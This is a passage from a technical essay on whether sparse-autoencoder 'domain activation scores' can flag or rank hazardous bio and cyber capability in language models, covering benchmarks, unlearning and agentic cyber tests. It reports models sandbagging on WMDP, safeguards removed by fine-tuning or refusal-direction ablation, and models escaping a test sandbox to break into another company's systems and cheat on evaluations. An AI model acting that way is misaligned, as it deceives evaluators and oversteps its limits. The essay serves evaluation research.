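Whether the malware feature belongs in a cyber catalogue depends on the selection rule. It belongs there by its label, but none of the ten strongest output tokens that Neuronpedia lists for it relates to software, so by its effect on the output it looks like another general danger feature. The weapons feature promotes word fragments with no visible link to weapons. Its label could still describe the text that activates it, or the label could be wrong.

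Suppose, for simplicity, that all five features are equally strong whenever they are active. Compared with a danger score that uses only feature 2964, adding the other four multiplies the summed score on ordinary text by 2.1 and cuts the mean across features by 58%. The number of tokens with at least one active feature could stay the same or more than double, depending on how often the features are active together.

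The overlap extends across layers. Neuronpedia also has a feature for danger and risk at layer 15 and, in a narrower dictionary, one for danger or hazardous situations at layer 5. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so a score summed over several layers may count one mention of danger three times.

Label quality also varies within a single dictionary. Paulo and Belrose scored labels by how well they predicted which passages would activate the feature, on a balanced test where guessing would score about 0.5. The average label scored 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62. If one model has better labels than another, its catalogue will contain fewer irrelevant features, and its score will differ for that reason alone.

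### Scale, depth and tokens

Feature activity has no natural unit. In an SAE with ReLU, multiplying a feature's encoder weights and bias by ten and dividing its decoder direction by ten makes the activity ten times as high but leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. Many training recipes remove this freedom to rescale by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1. *Aligned Training* (2026) names that freedom as one of the reasons standard SAEs differ between seeds, and proposes a training method that makes dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B more stable.

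Even with fixed lengths, activity depends on the size of the model's activations. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base version, the model before chat training. Chat training could therefore raise a raw score without adding any knowledge of biology.

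Features at the same relative depth in two models may also be of different kinds. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied features using the model's weights, without running any text through the model. They compared each feature's encoder with the model's table of input tokens to see which tokens would activate the feature, and its decoder with the output table to see which tokens the feature would promote. They counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent cluster, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust".

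On the output side, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed this test, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the early layers and more than half did in the last. Its early features were tied to input tokens instead. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma 2 using one table for both input and output tokens, while Llama 3.1 has two. They also tested their predictions by removing features from running models. As predicted, in at least 88% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a matched feature that had failed the test.

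A score from an early layer might therefore measure mostly the recognition of input words in Llama, but a mixture of input and output roles in Gemma. Many features in the middle layers also affect where the next layer attends, and a label based on text may not capture this role at all.

Tokenisation adds a smaller distortion. If a passage takes 100 tokens in one model and 125 in another, and the total feature activity is 50 in both, the averages per token are 0.5 and 0.4. Chat formatting can also affect the score. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, so including those markers could considerably change the score of a short prompt. If each model writes its own answers, longer answers also raise a score that is summed over tokens.

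### Normalising within each model

The obvious remedy is the normalisation against neutral text that is already built into the domain score. It works well against uniform distortions. If a new SAE or a larger activation scale changes every raw score from *r* to *kr* + *c*, with *k* positive, then

$$\frac{(kr + c) - (k\mu + c)}{k\sigma} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

and the normalised score stays the same. A clean split of the catalogue is a distortion of this kind, because it multiplies the mean by the same factor on every text.

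Other changes affect some texts more than others. Suppose the narrow "virus" feature is also weakly active on phrases like "viral video" in the neutral text, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.1 each. The normalised score is then (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 5. A wider SAE with a clean split should also give 5. But if it also moves "viral video" to a new feature outside the catalogue, the neutral mean and standard deviation might both fall to 0.04. The score would then be (0.4 − 0.04) / 0.04 = 9, and the model would look almost twice as responsive to biology because of the cleaner dictionary.

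Control domains might help with this. A designer could score harmless technical subjects, such as botany and contract law, with catalogues built in the same way, and divide the biology score by their average. Any factor that raises every domain's score by the same proportion would then cancel out. This would not correct for an SAE that splits some subjects more finely than others. One trained on a lot of medical text, for example, will probably have finer features for biology than for contract law.

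Ranks remove even more of the scale. A designer could rank all the prompts within each model by raw score and record how high the biology prompts come. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the ranks the same, but ranks saturate quickly. If every biology prompt scores above every neutral one in two models, both models get the same result, even if their normalised scores are 2 and 4. Ranks are therefore suitable for flagging text but of little use for ranking capable models.

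No published study appears to have tested control-domain or rank-based scores between models. Another candidate, counting active features, has been partly tested. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summed each feature's activations over the tokens of a text and replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1, and with 0 otherwise. Classifiers using these simplified features did about as well as those using the full values of the strongest activations. But the threshold is in units of activation, so a feature with a total of 0.8 in a base model would count as inactive, then as active if the chat model amplified it to 1.2.

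### One dictionary for several models

A more thorough solution is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. Minder and colleagues studied one method, the crosscoder, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one shared activity *f* for each feature *j*. Each feature has a separate direction *d* in each model, so the rebuilt vectors are

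$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

This gives both models the same catalogue, with the same labels. But they also share the same feature activity, so an ordinary domain score would be identical for both. Any difference between the models lies in the lengths of the directions, so a designer could weight each feature's activity by the length of its direction in the model being scored.

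However, those lengths can be misleading. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model because their directions in the base model had almost no length, but most were artefacts. In some cases, the sparsity penalty had shrunk the base direction to nothing even though the base model still represented the concept. In others, different features already represented the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues detected both problems by testing how well a rescaled copy of the chat direction could explain the base model's activations.

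A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided these errors. It limits the number of active features instead of penalising their size. Its chat-specific features were easier to interpret, but several were for different kinds of refusal, and these could again make a more cautious model look more dangerous.

Even a good crosscoder captures only part of the difference between two models. When Minder and colleagues used the crosscoder's features to convert base activations into chat activations, the gap between the two models' outputs shrank by 59% over full answers. Swapping in the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct shrank the gap slightly more. A domain score built on the features would miss whatever that part contains.

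Similar artefacts appeared in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained further for reasoning or medicine, but every comparison was between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. These comparisons are relevant to the warning claim, because successive versions of a model may share a base model. Comparing Gemma with Llama is harder because their tokenisers divide text differently, so their activations don't pair up token by token.

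Universal SAEs extend the idea to a group of models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one set of features. The features computed from any one model's activations must reconstruct the activations of every model. Each encoder produces separate feature activations for its own model, which is closer to what a domain score needs. But training favours features that behave alike across the models, so it may suppress the differences in strength that a ranking depends on.

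### Transferring a classifier

A designer could also compare the predictions of classifiers trained on the features, instead of the features themselves. Gallifant and colleagues found that features from Gemma 2 2B predict the behaviour of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They describe this as transfer between the models, but they did not take a classifier trained on one model's features and apply it to the other's.

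The 9B model answered factual questions, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers as right or wrong. A new classifier, trained on the 2B model's SAE features for the same questions, then predicted whether the 9B model had been right. Its predictions were nearly as good as those based on the 9B model's own features, and sometimes better. With the correct supporting text in the prompt, the classifiers scored above 80 out of 100 on macro-F1. Removing or swapping that text lowered the score by about 20%.

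This is useful for oversight, since a small model can help predict when a larger one will fail, but it is discouraging for comparing capability. The 2B model's activations cannot contain facts that only the 9B model has learned. If those activations predict the 9B model's success as well as its own features do, the classifiers are probably detecting which questions are easy or well supported by the text. Their scores would then be weak evidence of which model knows more.

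### Which models have public SAEs

By the end of 2026, public SAEs covered at least the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the main collections as of June and added its own, promising to release the weights within months.

| Collection | Models | Features per SAE | Training text |
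|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K or 128K | SlimPajama, a public dataset |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 16K to 256K | Proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 16K to 256K | Proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32K to 80K | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Chat versions of Qwen3, up to 8B | 16K or 65K | FineWeb-Edu, public educational text |

A study that used all five would mix differences between models with differences in width, training text and SAE design. The cleanest public comparison is within one family. Gallifant and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because its SAEs had matching training settings, and they used 65,000 features for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model to keep dictionary size in proportion to model size. This approach controls for much of the SAE's influence, but it leaves only a few models to compare.

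The strongest models are closed, which limits the score's use much more. Outside testers can give a closed model a virology exam through its interface, but they cannot read its activations, so only the developer can train an SAE on it and compute a score. Outsiders would have to validate the method on weaker open models and assume that the relationship holds for stronger ones. If two developers each published a biology score from a private SAE, a regulator could not tell from the scores which model was more dangerous. To have any chance of making the scores comparable, the developers would at least need to use the same prompts and catalogue rule, match their SAEs as closely as possible, and publish how much each score varies between seeds.

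## Should the score follow results on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks?

A domain activation score is more likely to agree with a hazardous-knowledge benchmark than with an agentic cyber task or an uplift study. Benchmark questions mostly test whether the model has stored the right fact, and they don't require tools, a long plan or a human partner. Stored knowledge is one of the things that can raise feature activity.

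The topic of a question also raises the activity that the domain score measures, so the score can agree with benchmark results across models only if knowing the answer raises that activity further.

### WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes a version with 4,157 questions. Later studies use a version with 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it, and left out anything they judged too sensitive to publish.

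According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into the necessary steps. They also kept 122 biology questions private because they were sensitive. Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after the team tried to remove the models' hazardous knowledge. The test was small, but it suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous ones.

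The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work with viruses, including what to do when an experiment fails. The July 2026 release has 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. A model choosing at random would answer correctly at most about one time in 16, compared with one in four on WMDP.

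Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the text-only questions for 13 open-weight models. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%. Reflection's own Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52%. Human experts scored 21.1%.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose with size in Meta's Llama 3 family, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Early models scored much lower on the cybersecurity questions than on the biology ones. Yi-34B, for example, scored 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cybersecurity.

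### Saturation and shortcuts

A correlation requires models that differ. Suppose that benchmark accuracy measured knowledge perfectly, and that the domain score equalled knowledge plus some noise from the dictionary and other sources. The correlation between them would be

$$r = \frac{\sigma_K}{\sqrt{\sigma_K^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}},$$

where σ with subscript *K* is the spread of knowledge across the models and σ with subscript ε is the spread of the noise. If the noise is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy and the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.89. If all the models are near the top of the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1 point, it drops to 0.20. The domain score is exactly as good as before.

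Current models probably score too close together on WMDP's biology questions, since a Llama model from 2024 already reached about 85%. Adding small or old models would widen the range of scores, but those models are also weaker at almost everything else.

Top scores on the VCT are further from the maximum, but the leading models are still close together. At least six of the 13 models scored between 50.5% and 56.4%. With only 107 questions, an accuracy near 52% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a different set of similar questions could easily change the order. Giving every model the same questions cancels only some of this error.

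Another problem is that models can get some WMDP questions right by using shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three language models that were shown only the options, without the questions, chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. O'Brien and colleagues set these questions aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

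A model that is good at spotting the likely answer can therefore gain points without knowing more virology. Even a domain score that tracked knowledge perfectly would not reflect those points, so it would agree less well with the full benchmark than with the robust questions.

### Suppressing the hazardous features

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Several teams have tried this with SAE features. They select features that are active on hazardous text, suppress them while the model answers WMDP questions, and measure how much its accuracy falls. This tests whether the features can affect the benchmark result, which a correlation cannot show.

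Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used the chat versions of two small Google models, the original Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They measured how often each feature was active on biology papers about hazardous topics and on Wikipedia text. They discarded features active too often on Wikipedia (on more than 1% of tokens, for example) and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the papers. To be confident that a model knew an answer, they kept only questions it got right in all 24 orders of the options. For Gemma 2B, this left 172 of the 1,273 biology questions.

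One of Gemma 2B's features responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. When Farrell and colleagues set it to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, with a probability above 99%. They found that setting features to zero was generally ineffective. The model switched to a wrong answer only when they forced the feature down to about −20. SAE features are never naturally negative, so this puts the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce.

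This poses a problem for domain scores, which add up the ordinary activity of features. Removing that activity left the answer unchanged, perhaps because other features or layers carried the same information.

In another test, the team used the chosen features to detect biology but pushed the activations in the directions of random features. Most of the unlearning disappeared in Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2B the random directions worked just as well as the chosen ones, so the fall in accuracy there may have come from general disruption.

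Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, chose features by comparing the hazardous papers with harmless biology papers. This is a better contrast than Wikipedia because it should remove features that respond to biology in general. They discarded features active on more than about 0.01% of tokens in the harmless papers and, from the rest, kept those most often active on the hazardous papers. Their first method, Clamp Prime, sets five of these features to −300 whenever their activity passes a small threshold. Their second, Refusal Clamp, checks ten features and, if any is active enough, sets a single feature labelled as refusal to −500.

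*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method that examines the whole prompt before intervening. It takes the 5% of features whose average squared activity is highest on hazardous papers relative to Wikipedia, and catalogues the most active of these. It then calculates the share of the prompt's tokens on which at least one catalogued feature is active. If that share is higher than in 95% of Wikipedia passages, the method sets the catalogued features to a large negative value. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged.

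| Method | Model | WMDP biology, before and after | Unrelated subjects, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' method, rerun by Muhamed and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, chat | 100% → 59.2% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | Gemma 2 2B, chat | 100% → 29.6% | 100% → 99.3% |
| Clamp Prime | Gemma 2 2B, base | 58.6% → 29.9% | 57.1% → 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | Gemma 2 2B, base | 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% |

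The first two rows start at 100% because they include only questions that the model had answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. The unrelated subjects were history, geography, computer science and human ageing. All four methods lowered WMDP accuracy far more than accuracy on these subjects, and three of them brought it close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Side effects look larger when they are measured on subjects closer to the hazardous knowledge. When Li and colleagues tested their own unlearning method, which changes the model's weights, the model kept most of its accuracy on college biology but lost much of its accuracy on introductory virology, a loss that a history test would not reveal.

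The layer also matters. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) suppressed cybersecurity features at six layers in a small Gemma model. WMDP accuracy fell most when they did this at layer 3, the earliest they tried. This doesn't necessarily mean layer 3 holds most of the knowledge, since an earlier change can disrupt more of the layers that follow.

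### Why suppression does not rank models

Features can pass these tests just by detecting the topic. In Refusal Clamp, the biology features only trigger the intervention, and a separate refusal feature lowers accuracy almost to chance. The trigger in Dynamic SAE Guardrails is a simple domain score, the share of tokens with an active catalogued feature. It separated WMDP questions from general-knowledge questions well, which is more evidence for the flagging claim.

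Even if the features did hold the knowledge, the experiments would not support the ranking claim. They change the features inside one model, while a ranking compares the ordinary activity of different models. For example, two models could have equally active biology features but score 58% and 85% on a benchmark, and suppressing those features could lower both results to 25%.

The size of the fall might rank models better than the activity does, but measuring the fall requires running the benchmark, so it could not replace the benchmark.

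### When the benchmark supplies its own features

These teams chose features using hazardous papers from a collection that Li and colleagues released with WMDP. The collection includes the papers used to develop WMDP's biology questions, so a catalogue built this way is matched to the benchmark. If its score correlated with WMDP results across models, the reason might be that some models had learned more from those particular papers. The score could still fail on hazardous biology that the papers do not cover.

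The choice of settings can introduce the same problem. Muhamed and colleagues report the settings that gave the lowest WMDP accuracy while preserving at least 99% of accuracy on unrelated subjects. Because the settings were chosen partly by performance on the test questions, the method's result probably looks a little better than it would on new questions.

The effect could be much larger in a comparison between models, because there would be many features and few models. Suppose a researcher matched 16,000 features across ten models and kept the ones that correlated best with WMDP scores. Even if no feature had anything to do with knowledge, about 40 would correlate above 0.8 by chance.

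A validation study could avoid this problem by choosing its catalogue from feature labels. Muhamed and colleagues did this in another experiment, where they chose 20 features for each domain by searching Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", without using WMDP's papers. This version still did better than Farrell and colleagues' method, although the team chose its trigger threshold by trying several values. A validation study could fix every setting in advance and use the VCT as a second criterion, since a catalogue chosen from labels has no special connection to the VCT's questions.

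### Refusals and deliberate mistakes

A response marked wrong does not always mean that a model lacks the knowledge, because it may be a refusal. Reflection AI does not count refusals separately on the VCT, so they lower accuracy just as wrong answers do. It did count them separately on another test, World-Class Biology, where Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Excluding those refusals raised Beam's accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth.

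Refusals could even reverse a real correlation, because safety training that makes a model refuse questions lowers its benchmark result and may also raise its domain score.

Dombrowski and colleagues largely avoid this problem on WMDP. They calculate how likely the model is to begin its response with A, B, C or D and count the most likely letter as its answer. This gives them an answer even if the model would most likely refuse.

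They then removed the models' safeguards, either by training the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing the weights so that the models could no longer use a direction associated with refusal. Most of the original Llama models had complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, compliance rose as high as 95%, while WMDP accuracy hardly changed.

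A developer could easily check a domain score by computing it before and after removing a model's safeguards. If the score follows stored knowledge, it should hardly change, because removing them has little effect on that knowledge. A large change would mean that the score partly measures the model's caution.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct. In an informal experiment on 1,000 WMDP questions, a prompt that induced sandbagging cut the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 58.6% to 15.6%. Random guessing would have given about 25%, so the model was probably recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them.

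The testers tried to recover the lost accuracy by raising and lowering 15 SAE features. Changing some features related to testing or sandbagging recovered part of it, but so did changing a feature for Japanese emoticons. Telling the model that it was deployed and no longer being evaluated also worked. Steering with features is therefore not yet a reliable way to find out what a sandbagging model knows. Scoring by the most likely answer letter may not help either, because the model can make the correct letter less likely. Training the model on correct answers is a better way to obtain a trustworthy criterion, and it restored full ability in the sandbagging audit described earlier.

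Unlearning can also make a benchmark result misleadingly low. Farrell and colleagues cite work on a model trained with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. Removing a single direction from the model's activations restored a significant part of the lost knowledge. A low WMDP score is good evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only if the model has not been trained to suppress that knowledge.

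### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues produced that ignorance more directly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full text and others on text with documents about hazardous biology filtered out. The strictest filter rejected any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178 and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

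| Test | Full training text | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| WMDP biology, robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| WMDP biology, options never shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |

For the third test, the team calculated the probability the model gave each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. The filtered model did no better than chance on this test.

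Surprisingly, filtering lowered accuracy most on the shortcut questions. Many of these apparently depend on biology knowledge. One asks what an enzyme does when influenza copies itself, and a model that knows about influenza could pick the true statement from the options without seeing the question. Removing all 405 shortcut questions may therefore discard some useful evidence.

The filtered models could still understand biology, since they did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer. Almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice examples raised accuracy on the robust questions by only about 2 points, both with and without a filter, so the models already had enough practice with the format.

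These models are almost ideal for testing a domain score, and the team has released them. A researcher could train SAEs with several seeds on the filtered and unfiltered models, then run the same virology text through each model and its SAEs. The score should be about the same in both models if it measures topic, but clearly lower in the filtered one if it measures stored knowledge.

A lower score would need careful interpretation, because the filter also removed much of the vocabulary. The filtered model may have no feature for a virus family that was rare in its training data, even if it could understand a passage on the subject. Because O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from WMDP's papers, the researcher should also compare the models on a separate virology test.

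O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps to see whether the knowledge would return, and filtering held it back for longer than other safeguards did. Measuring the domain score and benchmark accuracy at intervals during such training would show whether they rise together, as the warning claim requires.

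## Should the score follow results on agentic cyber tasks?

Agentic cyber tasks test whether a model can apply its security knowledge. One common task is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which a model exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must work through a simulated network in a long chain of steps. In both, the model acts through a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands and returns the output.

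In an agentic cyber task, the model has to plan, choose tools, detect failures and try other approaches before it runs out of tokens. A score computed on a fixed set of prompts doesn't directly measure these abilities.

### One model, two success rates

Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19.$$

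If the model can notice each mistake and retry once, the chance becomes

$$(1 - 0.05^2)^{32} \approx 0.92.$$

The steps in a real task are not independent, and some mistakes can't be undone. Still, a larger token budget or a scaffold that reports errors clearly could greatly improve a model's results without teaching it anything.

A model's domain score would be the same under two different test setups, because the same weights process the same prompts. If testers use different setups for different models, the task results will vary in ways that no fixed-prompt score can match. Using one setup for every model solves that problem, but the choice of setup may still affect how the models rank.

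According to AISI, many earlier models soon stopped improving with more tokens because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. Since November 2025, frontier models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A low token cap therefore lowers newer models' results most, and a domain score might match the models' ranking on these tasks under one cap but not under another.

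Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four.

Safeguards can change which model a tester is measuring. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable blocks some cybersecurity tasks and sends others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A cyber test of the public product could therefore partly measure Opus, while a domain score computed on Fable's activations would measure only Fable.

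### More knowledge, the same success rate

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compares Nova Premier with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on public cybersecurity questions, but its success rate on 40 CTF challenges was no higher. A domain score that tracked security knowledge would have risen between the two models, and it would have been a mistake to read that rise as a warning about hacking ability.

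That conclusion depends on whether the CTF result measures ability fairly, which is doubtful. The team counted only challenges solved in a single response, which leaves little room to recover from mistakes. The sample was also small. If a model solves about a fifth of 40 challenges, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement.

Safeguards also caused some of the failures. In one attempt, the model identified the weakness and outlined a way to exploit it before content filters blocked the rest. In several others, it described a sensible approach but did not carry it out. Krishna and colleagues attribute much of this to safety training, but the model may have been unable to finish. Running the challenges without filters, on a version trained not to refuse, would have helped to settle the question. If safeguards were the main cause, hacking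 ability may have risen despite the failures, and the domain score's warning would have been justified.

In biology, the same two models differed more in practical skill than in knowledge. Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP's biology questions, only 2 points higher than the other model, but it scored 48% on correcting faulty laboratory protocols, compared with 34%. A score that followed stored facts would not have reflected most of that improvement.

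A more recent study, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 leading models on three levels of cyber ability. The models answered 600 multiple-choice questions on security, some of them from WMDP, attempted 200 CTF-style problems in writing, and wrote exploit code, which an automatic grader ran, for another 200 tasks. Rankings on the three levels could show whether a domain score follows knowledge, problem-solving or working attacks. But Huang and colleagues average the levels into one cyber score per model, so their results don't show whether the models rank differently at each level.

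Their comparison across subjects does suggest that models with similar knowledge can differ in execution. Scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74 (out of 1), while scores for cyber ability and autonomous work varied considerably more. Qwen3-14B, the smallest model, had hazardous knowledge comparable to the others' but was much worse at autonomous work and cyber exploitation. An interpretability-based score that followed knowledge might therefore place it close to far more capable agents. The evidence is indirect, because it compares knowledge of weapons with performance on computing tasks, and the weapons tests also included some practical design problems.

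"Cyber" also covers skills that do not necessarily improve together. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos-grade hype* describes a security company's test in which agents repair vulnerable code while keeping it working. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.8% on functionality but only 19.0% on security, despite strong results on offensive tests. Features for software vulnerabilities would presumably be active in both repair and attack tasks.

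Some of the relevant skill may not be specific to cybersecurity. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill probably comes from its general capabilities rather than targeted training, which is another reason to doubt catalogues made only of cyber features.

### Which tests still separate the best models

By late 2026, several standard cyber tests had become too easy for leading models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as stronger at cyber tasks overall than any of its earlier models. Their system card reports results on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

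Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges, no longer separates the strongest models. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran.

AISI's own suite of short, self-contained tasks is also almost too easy to measure the newest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI uses a simple scaffold and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate this length. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

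The table combines these results with the figures that noze reports from OpenAI and AISI's range results from May 2026.

| Test | Results | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 challenges | Mythos Preview 100% | None |
| AISI's six longest short-suite tasks | Mythos Preview 100%, GPT-5.5 close behind | Almost none |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra 100% | None for Astra |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 version | GPT-6 Astra 39.0% | Plenty |
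| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, Fable 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, Opus 5 22.0% | Plenty |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step range | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | Some |
| "Cooling Tower", a second range | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 attempts | Some |

The ranges are more realistic than single puzzles, but with only ten attempts per model, a difference of 6 to 3 could easily be chance. AISI also notes that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

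Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the first comparisons between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used nearly saturated benchmarks, which hid Mythos Preview's much greater ability to develop exploits. Some testers had also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before release, that really was close to GPT-5.5. AISI likewise got stronger results from a newer checkpoint than from the one it had tested first. To check the warning claim, researchers therefore have to compute the domain score on the same checkpoint they use for the behavioural test. Such checkpoints could be very useful, because testing the claim requires closely spaced versions of a model.

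Outside researchers can only score models with open weights. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the models with public SAEs are mostly much smaller and would probably fail nearly all of the hardest tasks. Older suites such as Cybench could still be useful for testing a panel of small models.

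Cheating makes some successes hard to interpret. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In the same month, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A model that cheats this way may get credit for a task it never solved, although the escape itself takes considerable hacking skill. Testers need to read the transcripts before they use a success rate as a criterion for the score.

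### Scoring a long trajectory

A designer could compute the score while an agent works instead of on fixed prompts. The score would then reflect what the agent did in a particular setup. But each agent produces its own trajectory (the full record of its messages, commands and results), so the rule for combining activity over the tokens would affect the score more.

Averaging over all the tokens can rank an agent that fails above one that succeeds. Suppose a skilled agent finishes a task in 2,000 tokens, and its cyber features have an activity of 5 on 200 of them and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 0.5. A weaker agent gets stuck, rereads security logs and fails after 20,000 tokens, with an activity of 5 on 8,000 of them and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 2, four times the skilled agent's.

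Taking the peak gives both agents a 5. It also keeps a brief, important moment from being averaged out over a long trajectory, which is why Google DeepMind's simple probe missed attacks in very long prompts. But a longer trajectory is more likely to contain an unusually high value, and a quoted paragraph from a security manual might be enough to produce one.

Another option is to measure activity just before each action. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, did this to predict whether an agent needs a tool at its next step. They averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens before the decision and then applied the SAE. A domain score could use the same method. If action *k* begins at token *t* with subscript *k*, and there are *K* actions, then

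$$\bar h_k = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{t=t_k-32}^{t_k-1} h_t, \qquad S_{\text{decision}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_D(\bar h_k),$$

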